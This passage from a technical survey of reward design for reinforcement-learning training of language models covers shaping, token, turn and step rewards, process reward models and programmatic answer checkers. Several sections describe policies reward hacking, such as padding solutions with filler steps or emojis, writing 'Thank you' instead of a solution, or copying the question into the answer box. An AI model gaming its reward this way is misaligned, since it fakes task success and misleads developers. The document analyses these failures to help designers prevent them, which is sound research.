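|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "40" | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| "8" | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| end-of-text | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

If the third token is "9", the new rewards are 0, +0.3, −0.8 and 0, which sum to −0.5. The correct response still scores 1 more than the wrong one.

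This potential produces the same credits as the perfect critic. Klassen says the ideal potential is the best expected return obtainable from each state, since it would make learning easy, and suggests approximating it. A poor potential is safe in theory but unhelpful. If Φ after "40" were 0.1 instead of 0.8, the new rewards for "408" would be 0, −0.4, +0.9 and 0. They would still sum to 0.5, but a learner would have to continue despite an early penalty to find out that "40" was a good start.

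The condition on finished responses is easy to miss, but it matters for language models because every finished response is a different ending. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, the totals are 110 and 1,000, so the learner prefers the ending with no reward.

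Suppose a designer sets Φ to 0.01 times the number of tokens written and forgets to reset it to zero at the end. A wrong response of 200 tokens then gets a total reward of 2, while a correct one of four tokens gets 1.04. Φ also has to be reset when the length limit cuts off a response, because Grześ's condition applies wherever an episode stops.

### Spreading one score over the tokens

A reward model trained on human comparisons gives one score per response. In 2024, when PPO was the usual algorithm for training on such scores, several groups tried to divide the score among the tokens. These methods are now mainly of historical interest, because GRPO and similar algorithms give every token in a response the same advantage. The 2024 results are still relevant to whether finer rewards are worth the extra work.

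Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divided the reward model's score among the tokens using its attention weights, which indicate how much the model uses each token to compute the score. They averaged the weights in the last layer, rescaled them to sum to 1 over the response and gave each token that share of the score. They compared the average reward during training with this method to the averages from giving the whole reward to the last token and from giving all tokens equal shares.

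| Task | Attention shares | Last token only | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews (GPT-2) | 8.32 | 7.21 | 6.60 |
| Summaries (6 billion parameters) | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| Dialogue (7 billion parameters) | 6.55 | 5.78 | 6.44 |

In the dialogue task, splitting the reward equally among the tokens achieved most of the gain, although equal shares contain no information about which tokens mattered. Chan and colleagues also tested film reviews forced to different lengths. At 140 to 160 tokens, training often became unstable with the reward on the last token, but not with equal shares. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving PPO's critic an easier quantity to predict.

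One limitation is that attention weights are never negative, so every token's share of the reward has the same sign as the total. Even a good sentence gets a negative reward if the response scores −1.

Chan and colleagues argue that their method preserves the best policy because it is a case of potential-based shaping. The method does leave the total reward for a response unchanged, but its potential includes the score of the finished response, which a partial response does not determine when the policy samples its text. PPO weights each token by the rewards from that token onwards, and this can reverse a preference. Suppose the last token decides whether a response scores 1 or 0.5, and the attention on that token is 10% in the better response and 50% in the worse one. It then earns 0.1 in the better response and 0.25 in the worse one.

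*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems by running the reward model on every partial response and giving each token the change it causes in the score. If the score goes from 0.2 to 0.7 when the language model writes "Yes", that token earns 0.5. The token rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. This is exactly potential-based shaping, where the potential is the reward model's score until the response ends and zero after that.

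On question answering with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, RED reached an average reward of 3.48, compared with 1.46 for ordinary PPO. GPT-4 rated RED's responses above the starting model's 59.5% of the time, compared with 33.5% for PPO's. The gains elsewhere were often smaller. On summarisation with LLaMA 3, RED had a higher reward than PPO, but GPT-4 rated the two methods' summaries above the starting model's about equally often (78.5% for RED and 79% for PPO).

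Attention weights did worse than ordinary PPO in the question-answering tests of Li and colleagues, with an average reward of −0.43 on the same LLaMA model. Koo and colleagues later found that attention weights did slightly better than a last-token reward, with 6.24 against 5.94 on one dialogue dataset and 4.42 against 4.35 on another. Because the results of the three papers conflict, attention looks like an unreliable guide to which tokens were responsible for the score.

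Koo and colleagues tried two methods, SHAP and LIME, that hide tokens and measure how the reward model's score changes. On the first dataset, each method alone gave a slightly lower average reward than rewarding only the last token, but a higher win rate in comparisons judged by GPT-4 (about 54% against 49%). A tuned combination of the two reached a reward of 6.58 and a win rate of 56%. Finding that combination took 25 short training trials. The method also converts the token scores into positive shares, so it has the same sign problem as attention weights.

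Zhong and colleagues took token rewards from a model trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). This is reasonable because, for the best policy under a KL penalty, β times a token's log-ratio equals its reward plus the change in the best expected return, as Rafailov and colleagues had shown. The log-ratios are therefore a shaped version of the reward. Using these log-ratios in PPO, Zhong and colleagues improved on ordinary PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark on which a language model compares responses, and matched ordinary PPO's performance with an eighth of the data.

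### Tokens, segments and sentences

A single token often has no meaning of its own. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists tokens from Llama 3.1's vocabulary, such as "Brit", "ce" and "redd", whose contribution depends on what comes next. The usual reward model processes text from left to right, so it can't use later tokens to score an earlier one. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds that even human annotators find it hard to score single tokens.

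This objection is only partly right. The "40" in "408" is neither right nor wrong by itself, but writing it changes the chance of a correct answer. A token's credit is therefore well defined once there is a policy to finish the response. That credit is hard to estimate, and training a reward model only on complete responses does little to prepare it for the task.

Yin and colleagues rewarded short segments instead. They started a new segment wherever the model was unusually uncertain about the next token, since tokens inside a phrase are easier to predict than the first token of a new phrase. They trained a reward model to score each segment so that the average score across a response matched human comparisons of whole responses. Qiu and colleagues rewarded each sentence by the change in score from its start to its end, then combined the sentence rewards using learned weights.

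Both groups compared units of reward. The table gives win rates in per cent, first on AlpacaEval with a correction for length and then on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests. The opponents differ between the two papers, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| What receives a reward | Yin and colleagues, Phi-3-mini | Qiu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 27.1 / 31.3 | 59.7 / 58.7 |
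| Sentence | 25.6 / 32.8 | 71.5 / 63.0 |
| Segment | 31.1 / 34.0 | not tested |
| Token | 27.8 / 27.2 | 60.9 / 63.8 |
| Pieces, scored by a whole-response reward model | 14.4 / 11.1 | 65.0 / 61.4 |

The two papers reach different conclusions about sentence-level rewards. Yin and colleagues split text at punctuation marks, including commas, whereas Qiu and colleagues used a trained segmentation model and a different kind of reward model. These choices seem to matter as much as whether the reward is nominally for a response, a sentence or a token. Token rewards did better than whole-response rewards in some tests and worse in others. They also made responses much longer in Qiu and colleagues' experiments. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the average length on AlpacaEval was 2,190 with token rewards and 467 with whole-response rewards.

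Qiu and colleagues also isolated the effect of finer rewards. They used the same sentence-level reward model to give the policy either a reward for each sentence or only the combined score at the end. The 8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 71.5% with sentence rewards and 63.4% with the combined score. The 3-billion-parameter model had a length-corrected win rate of 60.3% with either.

The last row of the table shows the risk of using an existing reward model on pieces of text. When Yin and colleagues did this, the policy became worse than it had been before training (14.4 against 18.9 on AlpacaEval), and its responses shrank to less than half their original length. Their objective sums the scores of the segments, and raw scores of partial responses don't cancel as RED's differences do, so the objective may also have changed which policy is optimal.

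Qiu and colleagues did take differences. Their 8-billion-parameter model improved on both benchmarks, but their 3-billion-parameter model's win rate on Arena-Hard fell from 74.9% to 48.8%. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but a training run of limited length may end at a different policy.

Finer rewards also need their own normalisation. Yin and colleagues normalised each segment's reward using the mean and standard deviation typical of its position in the response. When they used no normalisation, or one mean and standard deviation for all positions, the model's AlpacaEval score fell from 31.1 to about 20 or less, below the 27.1 for whole-response rewards.

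For tasks with short answers and a reliable check, such as arithmetic, the evidence gives little reason to use anything finer than a single reward on the last token. Finer rewards are more attractive for long responses and learned reward models, provided that the reward model has learned to score the parts of a response it is given.

### Conversations and tool use

The definitions of x and y do not change when a model replies once to an existing conversation. They need more care when the model acts several times before it receives a reward, as when it sends "17 * 24" to a calculator, reads the result and then answers.

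*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) represents such an episode as an alternating sequence of observations, which are everything the model receives from outside, and actions, which are everything it writes. The first observation is the task prompt, and each later one, such as the calculator's "408", becomes part of the context for the model's next action. For the whole episode, x is therefore the task prompt and y is all of the model's outputs. For a single turn, x is the full history up to that point and y is the model's next output.

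The log-probability of an episode has two parts:

Σ log π(action | history) + Σ log P(observation | history, action)

Only the first part depends on the model's parameters. The second describes the calculator, the website or the user, and it drops out of the policy gradient, so a training program must leave the observation tokens out of the loss. If it included them, a high reward would make the model more likely to produce "408" in the calculator's place, which would train it to invent tool results. The same applies to a user's messages.

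The reward function can still use the observations as evidence for the score, though the credit goes to the text the model wrote. For example, it may need the calculator's result to check whether the model copied it correctly, or a user's last message to assess whether the conversation succeeded.

### Turn or episode

The simplest choice is one reward for the whole episode. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) describes how MemAgent, which reads long documents in pieces, runs several episodes for each question, scores each on its final answer and applies the resulting advantage to every token of every turn. With this method, if the model uses the calculator correctly but then answers "418", the correct calculation gets the same negative advantage as the wrong answer. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that assigning credit from a final reward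 becomes harder as interactions grow longer.

Rewarding each turn separately can undervalue turns that mainly help later ones. For example, a grader that sees only a clarifying question may score it poorly because it doesn't answer the user's request. Much of the 2026 work therefore tries to derive each turn's reward from the result of the whole episode.

*A²TGPO* (2026) builds on IGPO, a method that rewards each turn except the last by how much it changes the probability the policy gives to the known correct answer. If the calculator's result raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.95, the turn that called the calculator receives a reward of 0.45. The last turn receives the ordinary reward for the final answer.

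These turn rewards look like differences of a potential, but the last turn does not subtract the potential built up earlier. An episode that calls the calculator and then gives the wrong answer, "418", still totals 0.45. One that calls the calculator and gives the correct answer, "408", totals 1.45, compared with 1 for a correct answer without the tool. The reward therefore favours gathering information for its own sake. That may be useful in training a search agent, but the result of Ng and colleagues doesn't cover it.

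*TAMTRL* (2026) ties the turn rewards more tightly to the final result. Its model reads a long text in parts and updates a written memory at each turn. A teacher model scores every update, and the method multiplies that score by 1 if the final answer is correct and by 0 if it is wrong. Updates scored 0.9 and 0.4 receive those rewards in a successful episode and 0 in a failed one. The policy therefore can't gain reward by raising its teacher scores while answering incorrectly, but the rewards also don't distinguish good turns from bad ones in a failed episode. This matters most on hard tasks, where most episodes fail.

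The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes several other approaches:

- Turn-PPO keeps the episode's reward but treats each turn, together with the reply from the environment, as one large action, so the critic estimates a value per turn instead of per token.
- SWEET-RL trains a critic that has access to information the policy doesn't have.
- TARL asks a language model to judge each turn.
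- ITPO derives turn rewards from final results without training a separate reward model. In tutoring and recommendation tasks, it was competitive with trained turn-level critics at a fraction of the computing cost.

The choice of unit also affects discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99 per turn, the first of ten turns receives 91% of the final reward. If those turns contain 5,000 tokens and the same factor applies per token, the first turn receives almost none of it. A specification should therefore state whether its discount factor applies to tokens or turns.

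For a short task with a checkable result, an episode reward is the safer starting point, since it measures what the designer wants and offers no turn bonuses that the model could collect without completing the task. Turn rewards are worth their extra complexity when episodes are long and successes are rare. It is harder to establish how well they credit the right turns, because most evaluations still measure only whether the episode succeeded, as *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* observes.

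## Training with per-step rewards

In reasoning tasks, a step, such as one line of a calculation, is a natural unit between the token and the whole response. A reader can often tell whether a step is right, which is rarely possible for a single token. Researchers call a reward for each step a process reward, and a model that learns to give such rewards a process reward model. These models were useful for choosing among finished solutions well before anyone could reliably train a policy on them. Such training was difficult partly because a step score can mean several different things.

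### What a step score can mean

Suppose the policy works out 17 × 24 in four steps and makes a mistake in the third.

| Step | Is the step correct? | Chance of a correct answer after it | Change in that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0.5 | |
| "17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4" | Yes | 0.7 | +0.2 |
| "17 × 20 = 340" | Yes | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| "17 × 4 = 78" | No | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| "340 + 78 = 418" | Yes, given the step before | 0 | −0.1 |

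Correctness is a judgement about the step itself and does not depend on the policy that finishes the response. The chance of a correct answer after the step is the step's Q-value, the expected final reward if the policy takes the step and then continues as usual. The change in that chance from taking the step is the step's advantage. Q-values and advantages depend on the policy, since a stronger model might notice the slip in "17 × 4 = 78" and recover nine times in ten.

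The scores also differ for steps that are true but useless. If the policy opens with "17 is a prime number", the step is correct, the chance of success stays at 0.5 and the change is 0. A policy rewarded for correctness or for the chance of success gains each time it makes this remark, while one rewarded for the change gains nothing.

People usually provide the correctness labels. To estimate a Q-value, a program cuts the response off after the step, has a model finish it several times, and measures how often the final answer is right. Subtracting the estimate for the previous step gives the advantage. Labeling takes a lot of human time and sampling takes a lot of compute, so developers normally train a reward model on a fixed set of labels and use its predictions during training.

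Labels based on sampled continuations can confuse whether a step is correct with whether it can lead to a correct answer. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, sampled eight continuations from each step and labelled the step correct if any of them reached the right answer. If one continuation in ten recovers from "17 × 4 = 78", this wrong step is labelled correct 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸). A correct step in a hard problem, with the same chance of success, is labelled incorrect 43% of the time. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) points out more generally that a step can lead to a correct answer without being correct.

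The compute required also adds up quickly. Gao and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question, so if each answer has ten steps, one question needs 1,280 continuations at eight per step.

### Early success in selecting solutions

Much of the interest in per-step rewards comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), in which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI compared labels on steps with labels on final answers. A fixed model based on GPT-4 wrote solutions to problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics, and people marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get more from each label, the researchers prioritised labelling solutions that their current reward model rated highly despite a wrong final answer.

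"Let's Verify Step by Step" compares a process reward model, trained on labels for each step of a solution, with a reward model trained on whether the final answer was right. Each model chose one solution to each of 500 test problems, from as many as 1,860 candidates. The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. The final-answer model did only slightly better than a majority vote among the solutions, and it fell further behind the process reward model as the number of solutions grew. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions to each, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the final-answer model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

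This comparison was not controlled, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues trained both kinds on identical solutions, using their large process reward model in place of human labellers. Training on step labels still worked better at every dataset size. Uesato and colleagues had earlier found the two kinds of supervision about equally good on grade-school problems.

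However, Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the policy with reinforcement learning, so their result is about selecting solutions. Training differs in two ways. First, they scored a solution by multiplying its steps' probabilities of being correct, so one bad step makes the score low however many good steps surround it, whereas standard reinforcement learning adds rewards up. Second, selection considers only solutions that a fixed model would write anyway, whereas training moves the policy towards any text that scores highly, including text outside the reward model's training data.

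### What happens when step scores are added up

Suppose a reward model gives every plausible step 0.9 and every wrong step 0.1. The scores for a correct five-step answer sum to 4.5, while those for a 20-step answer with one wrong step sum to 19 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 17.2. The table compares several ways of combining the scores and includes a correct five-step answer padded with 15 filler steps. Gao and colleagues proposed the Clip and Delta corrections.

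| Rule | Correct, 5 steps | One wrong step in 20 | Correct, 5 steps plus 15 of filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 17.2 | 18.0 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Clip, with a threshold of 0.8 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO, adding the sum of the step scores to a reward for a correct final answer. The policy learned to exploit the sum by writing many short steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. On one question about a number sequence, its return reached 146. Accuracy on MATH was 24.9% before training and 30.6% after training on correctness alone. With the summed step scores added, it was 11.2% after one pass through the data and then fell further.

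Averaging the step rewards removes most of the reward for length, but padding still raises the reward of a wrong answer. A five-step answer with one wrong step has a mean of 0.74, and 15 more steps at 0.9 raise it to 0.86. In tests on artificially padded solutions, Gao and colleagues found that even after dividing by length, a solution with enough repetition could score higher than the original correct one.

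Clip replaces each score with min(score − η, 0), where η is a threshold. A step's reward is negative if it scores below η and zero otherwise, so extra steps can never raise the total. If η is set above the scores of good steps, Clip also penalizes length. With η = 0.95, for example, every step that scores 0.9 gets a reward of −0.05, so the padded answer in the table totals −1.0 and the short one −0.25.

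Delta gives each step its score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets only the reward for a correct answer. Adding up the rewards from any earlier step onwards cancels the later scores and leaves that step's score. The totals in the table are therefore all 0.9, the score of the first step, but training still discourages the wrong step because the return from there is 0.1 instead of 0.9. (Potential-based shaping subtracts the previous score, not the next one.) In theory, Delta leaves one incentive to pad. The last step has no step score, so adding a filler step that scores 0.9 before it gives a higher return at that point than finishing immediately.

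Both corrections kept training stable. With both applied, training reached 31.4% on MATH, compared with 30.6% when only correctness was rewarded. Together they also improved almost every measure across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The corrections make step scores usable, but a gain of 0.8 percentage points is small for the work involved. Adding a learned model that predicted whether the whole answer was right didn't help, since the actual check already supplied that information.

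Even with perfect step labels, the sum of step rewards would not be a good objective. In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) points out that a policy with 99% accuracy per step gets 99 steps right on average in a 100-step solution, but gets all 100 right only 37% of the time if errors are independent. The product of the step accuracies gives this probability, but it is hard to learn from because its gradient can be very small. At 95% accuracy per step, the product's gradient over 100 steps is about 0.6% of the sum's. Emadi proposes starting with the sum and moving towards the product as the policy becomes more accurate.

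### Rewarding the worst step

If a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, filler steps can't raise it and a wrong step still lowers it. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) bases a training method called PURE on this minimum, partly because earlier work on selecting among solutions had often scored each one by its worst step. In PURE, every step up to and including the worst one has the worst step's score as its return, and later steps have a return of 0.

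PURE's reward model gives wrong steps negative scores. Suppose it scores the four steps leading to "418" as 0.8, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.2. Under summation, the returns are 1.2, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.2, so training encourages the first two steps and discourages the calculation that went wrong. With the minimum, the returns are −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 and 0. Training then also penalises the two correct steps before the mistake, much as a whole-response reward would, and loses some of the precision that makes step scores attractive.

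The implementation multiplies each score by a weight proportional to exp(−score/T), with T = 0.1, so nearly all the weight goes to the lowest score. The rest of the training code stays the same.

Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. When they summed the step rewards, training collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 average accuracy had dropped to about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. When they used the minimum instead, training remained stable for more than 200 updates and reached the same accuracy on a 500-problem MATH test as training on answer checks, in about 30% as many updates. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over five mathematics benchmarks.

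| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Answer checks on all problems | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Step scores only, with the minimum | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Step scores, plus answer checks on 10% of problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

The combination did best on all three models, using answers to only about 800 problems. The most prominent figure, an average of 53.3% for one model, depends heavily on one benchmark, AMC23, where the combination scored 82.5% and answer checks alone scored 60.0%. Over the other four benchmarks, that model averaged 46.0% with the combination and 45.3% with answer checks alone. The gains on the other two models do not depend on AMC23. All the figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which favors runs that later deteriorate.

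The runs with step scores alone did go wrong, at around update 270 in the example that Cheng and colleagues describe. They saw three kinds of reward hacking:

- With summation, the policy wrote about how to approach the problem and never solved it.
- With a baseline that averaged over steps, responses with more steps received a larger penalty, so the policy learned to put everything into one enormous step. A baseline computed over tokens avoided this.
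- The policy wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model reads from left to right, so it scored such a step without knowing that no solution would follow. The minimum delayed this behaviour but did not prevent it.

Adding the answer checks mostly solved the last problem, but training could still fail. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the step rewards, the policy began producing long, repetitive responses that the answer checker still marked correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

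DeepSeek's R1 paper also lists process reward models as an unsuccessful attempt, as Cheng and colleagues note. PURE suggests that some of the failures came from summing the per-step rewards, but the empty responses show that a better formula cannot fully make up for a reward model that misjudges some responses.

### Are whole-response rewards harder to learn from?

If whole-response rewards needed vastly more data, step labels could be worth their cost despite these problems. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that under certain assumptions they do not. Their main result concerns a fixed dataset of n responses with H steps each, where only the total reward of each response is known. The learner fits a step-reward function whose sum matches the recorded totals, then gives the fitted rewards to an algorithm that expects step rewards. With high probability,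 the error in any policy's estimated average reward is at most of the order of

H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|R|/δ) / n )

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed probability of failure. C measures how well the data cover what the new policy does. It is the largest factor by which the new policy reaches any particular situation and takes a particular step there more often than the policy that produced the data. The data needed for a given accuracy grow with C and with H³. That is a substantial cost, but it is polynomial in the length of the response, not exponential.

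C refers to single steps, and the factor for whole responses can be much larger. If a policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 steps, it is about a million times as likely to write the whole response. The factor for single steps can stay small when many routes lead to the same situation, as they do for a robot moving around a room. But in a language model, the situation is usually all the text so far, so two different texts never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps then essentially reduces to coverage of whole responses. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees little about long responses because C may grow exponentially with length.

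Their other main result is more directly useful for writing a reward. The advantages of any policy μ can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best. A policy π then earns an average total of J(π) − J(μ), where J is the average of the original reward, and J(μ) does not depend on π. This is potential-based shaping, with μ's expected reward as the potential.

Q-values have no such guarantee. Jia and colleagues give an example with two openings, each followed by a choice of two finishes. The policy μ chooses the first opening and would choose the worse finish after either opening.

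| Opening and finish | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, better finish | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| First, worse finish | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Second, better finish | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| Second, worse finish | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A policy trained on the Q-values would choose the second opening and earn 2/3 instead of 1. The sum includes the expected result of the second opening when the policy chooses it, then includes the actual result at the finish. The same double counting rewards filler, because every filler step that leaves the chance of success at 0.9 adds another 0.9 to the sum.

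The guarantee for advantages assumes that the estimates are accurate on every step a policy might take. A reward model that gives "Thank you" a high score violates this assumption, whatever quantity its designer meant it to predict.

### Long chains and the critical horizon

Emadi argues that the gap between the two kinds of reward is real for long chains of reasoning. An early mistake changes what follows, but each later step blurs the difference. Let Δ² be the initial statistical difference between a good and a bad version of a step, and let η be the fraction of it that survives each later step. With n final outcomes, it is possible to tell the two versions apart only if the step lies within about

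ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

steps of the end. With a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1, this critical horizon is about 110 steps for η = 0.9 and 32 steps for η = 0.7. Doubling the data at η = 0.9 adds fewer than seven steps.

Sampling more continuations from the same point helps even less, because they tend to share errors. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49 between the outcomes of these continuations. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of them provides only about as much information as two independent ones.

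Emadi explains that Jia and colleagues' equivalence result doesn't apply here because coverage worsens exponentially with length. Jia and colleagues make the same caveat about text, so the two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

The horizon limits how well steps can be diagnosed, which is not quite the same as limiting how good a policy training can produce. If roughly half of all responses succeed, the good and bad versions of a step at the edge of the 110-step horizon differ by only about 0.05 percentage points in their chance of success, so misjudging that step reduces the expected reward very little under the current policy. The limit matters more if many such steps add up, or if the designer needs sound reasoning as well as a correct answer. Emadi tested the horizon formula on synthetic chains, so the figures above are illustrations, not measurements of language models.

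If the theory carries over, not every step needs a label. A check partway through reduces the number of steps the signal must travel, and evenly spaced checks work best when every step degrades the signal equally. For example, a 200-step solution with a horizon of 110 steps might need only one check, in the middle.

### Step checking learned from final answers

Outcome labels alone can teach a model to check steps. Fan and colleagues trained a language model as a verifier. It receives a problem and a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels every step and then predicts whether the solution is correct overall. The reward is 1 if this prediction is right and 0 otherwise, so the step labels don't directly affect the reward. The idea is that careful checking of the steps makes the overall prediction more accurate, so training reinforces it.

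On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, training on 3,200 solutions raised the F1 score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 60.3 to 85.2. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the human step labels in PRM800K scored 56.5. The improvement depended on written reasoning. In a separate comparison, a model that wrote out its reasoning gained 13.9 points, compared with 0.7 for one that gave only labels.

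Learning to judge outcomes does not always improve a model's judgment of individual steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model, got better at predicting whether solutions were correct, but its step labels got worse. Gains were also smaller for agents that use tools, which can fail a task by leaving out a necessary action.

This evidence is about a verifier, and it does not show that a policy rewarded for correct answers will learn to reason correctly. Fan and colleagues did not train a policy on the new step scores. When they used the scores to choose the best of eight solutions, average accuracy rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%, so a large improvement in finding errors may bring a small improvement in the final result. The method could still make step labels much cheaper to obtain.

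### Step-wise rubric rewards

In November 2026, Xie, Zhao and colleagues made a more direct attempt to revive per-step rewards in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*. They first checked the individual steps of about 1,000 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They found that 18.2% of the steps were wrong in solutions with a correct final answer, and 49.9% were right in solutions with an incorrect one. The step judgements were imperfect, since 18 solutions had a wrong final answer but no step marked as wrong.

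These figures overstate the problem in one way, since much of the error in a whole-response reward averages out over many samples. Averaging does not help with a faulty step that rarely affects the final answer, because a reward based only on the answer does not train the policy to avoid that step.

Xie and colleagues use a rubric, a list of grading criteria, for each problem. GPT-5 writes the rubrics by comparing correct and flawed solutions. Some criteria describe good practice, some describe likely mistakes, and some give a bonus for extras such as a cross-check. During training, a judge (a language model prompted to grade responses) decides whether the response meets each criterion and which step the criterion applies to.

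Each type of criterion has a fixed budget, so a longer list cannot produce a larger reward. Likely mistakes share a budget of −1.0. If a rubric for 17 × 24 lists two of them, a response with "17 × 4 = 78" in its third step loses 0.5. The program then normalises the scores for step 3 across all responses to the same prompt. If the other seven responses in a group of eight score 0 at that step, the faulty one gets −2.65 and the others get +0.38. The program adds these values to the ordinary advantage for a correct final answer, but only on the tokens of step 3. Step scores therefore never accumulate over a response, which removes the main incentive for padding.

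Xie and colleagues compared this with Rubrics as Rewards, which combines the rubric scores into one number for the whole response. Per-step rewards gave higher average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, by 3.57 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 2.75 points for a 32-billion-parameter model. On the 2025 AIME competition, the share of responses with a correct answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%, and the share that got stuck in repeated self-correction fell from 48.1% to 26.5%. Training collapsed without the normalisation of each step.

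The design compares responses by step number, but the third step of one solution may serve a different purpose from the third step of another. Separating the two advantages keeps errors in the rubric score out of the baseline for correctness, but a response that misleads the judge into marking a criterion as met still gets a higher advantage at that step. The incentive to game the rubric therefore remains, although Xie and colleagues argue that the separation removes it.

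### When per-step rewards are worth their cost

Step scores add little to a reliable answer check on arithmetic and other short tasks. They help more when answer keys are scarce. In PURE, training with step scores did well with answer keys for only a tenth of the problems. Step scores can also help on problems that the policy almost never solves, because even when every response in a group fails, they distinguish a response that went wrong at the last line from one that went wrong at the first. They can also help when the reasoning itself matters, as in tutoring or writing proofs, where a correct final answer is only part of what the designer wants.

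In each of these cases, the safest design keeps some final-answer checks in the reward and avoids adding up raw scores for correctness or for the chance of success. Advantages have the best theoretical support if the estimates are accurate. The minimum and Clip are simpler options for a reward model that already scores correctness. The theoretical case for step rewards is strongest for very long responses, but most training experiments so far have used mathematics problems and models with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

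## Rewards computed by a program

For a task such as computing 17 × 24, a short program can compute the reward without a labeller or a reward model. The program's author must decide what inputs it receives, how it extracts the answer from a response, which answers count as equal, and what number it returns.

### From a response to a number

A checking program usually has information that the policy lacks, such as a reference answer for arithmetic or a set of unit tests for code. Unit tests run the submitted program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. The policy should not see this information, because if the prompt contained all the tests, a program that merely stored the expected outputs would earn full reward.

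The simplest way to find the answer is to ask for it in a fixed place. A program that searched the whole response for "408" would also reward "The answer is not 408". *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) has the policy write its final answer between a pair of tags, and a program compares that text with the reference. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) uses a LaTeX box instead of tags.

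When answers are too varied for a fixed pattern, a language model can extract them from the responses. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use an ordinary program to compare the extracted answer with the reference. They hide the reference from the extractor, which might otherwise copy it instead of reading the response. They also don't allow the extractor to return a verdict such as "the answer is correct", because the program would then be checking only that verdict and not the answer itself.

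The table applies four matching rules to possible contents of the answer box for 17 × 24.

| Answer | Same text | Same number | Same value after evaluating expressions | Number within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 408.0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| four hundred and eight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 17 × 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 418 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

"408.0" should pass unless the prompt asks for a whole number. All four rules reject "four hundred and eight", although it is correct. The author can add a step that converts words to numbers, or ask for digits in the prompt. The most dangerous entry is "17 × 24". A rule that evaluates expressions accepts it, so a policy could earn full reward on every question by copying the question into the box. For this task, the program should accept only a single number.

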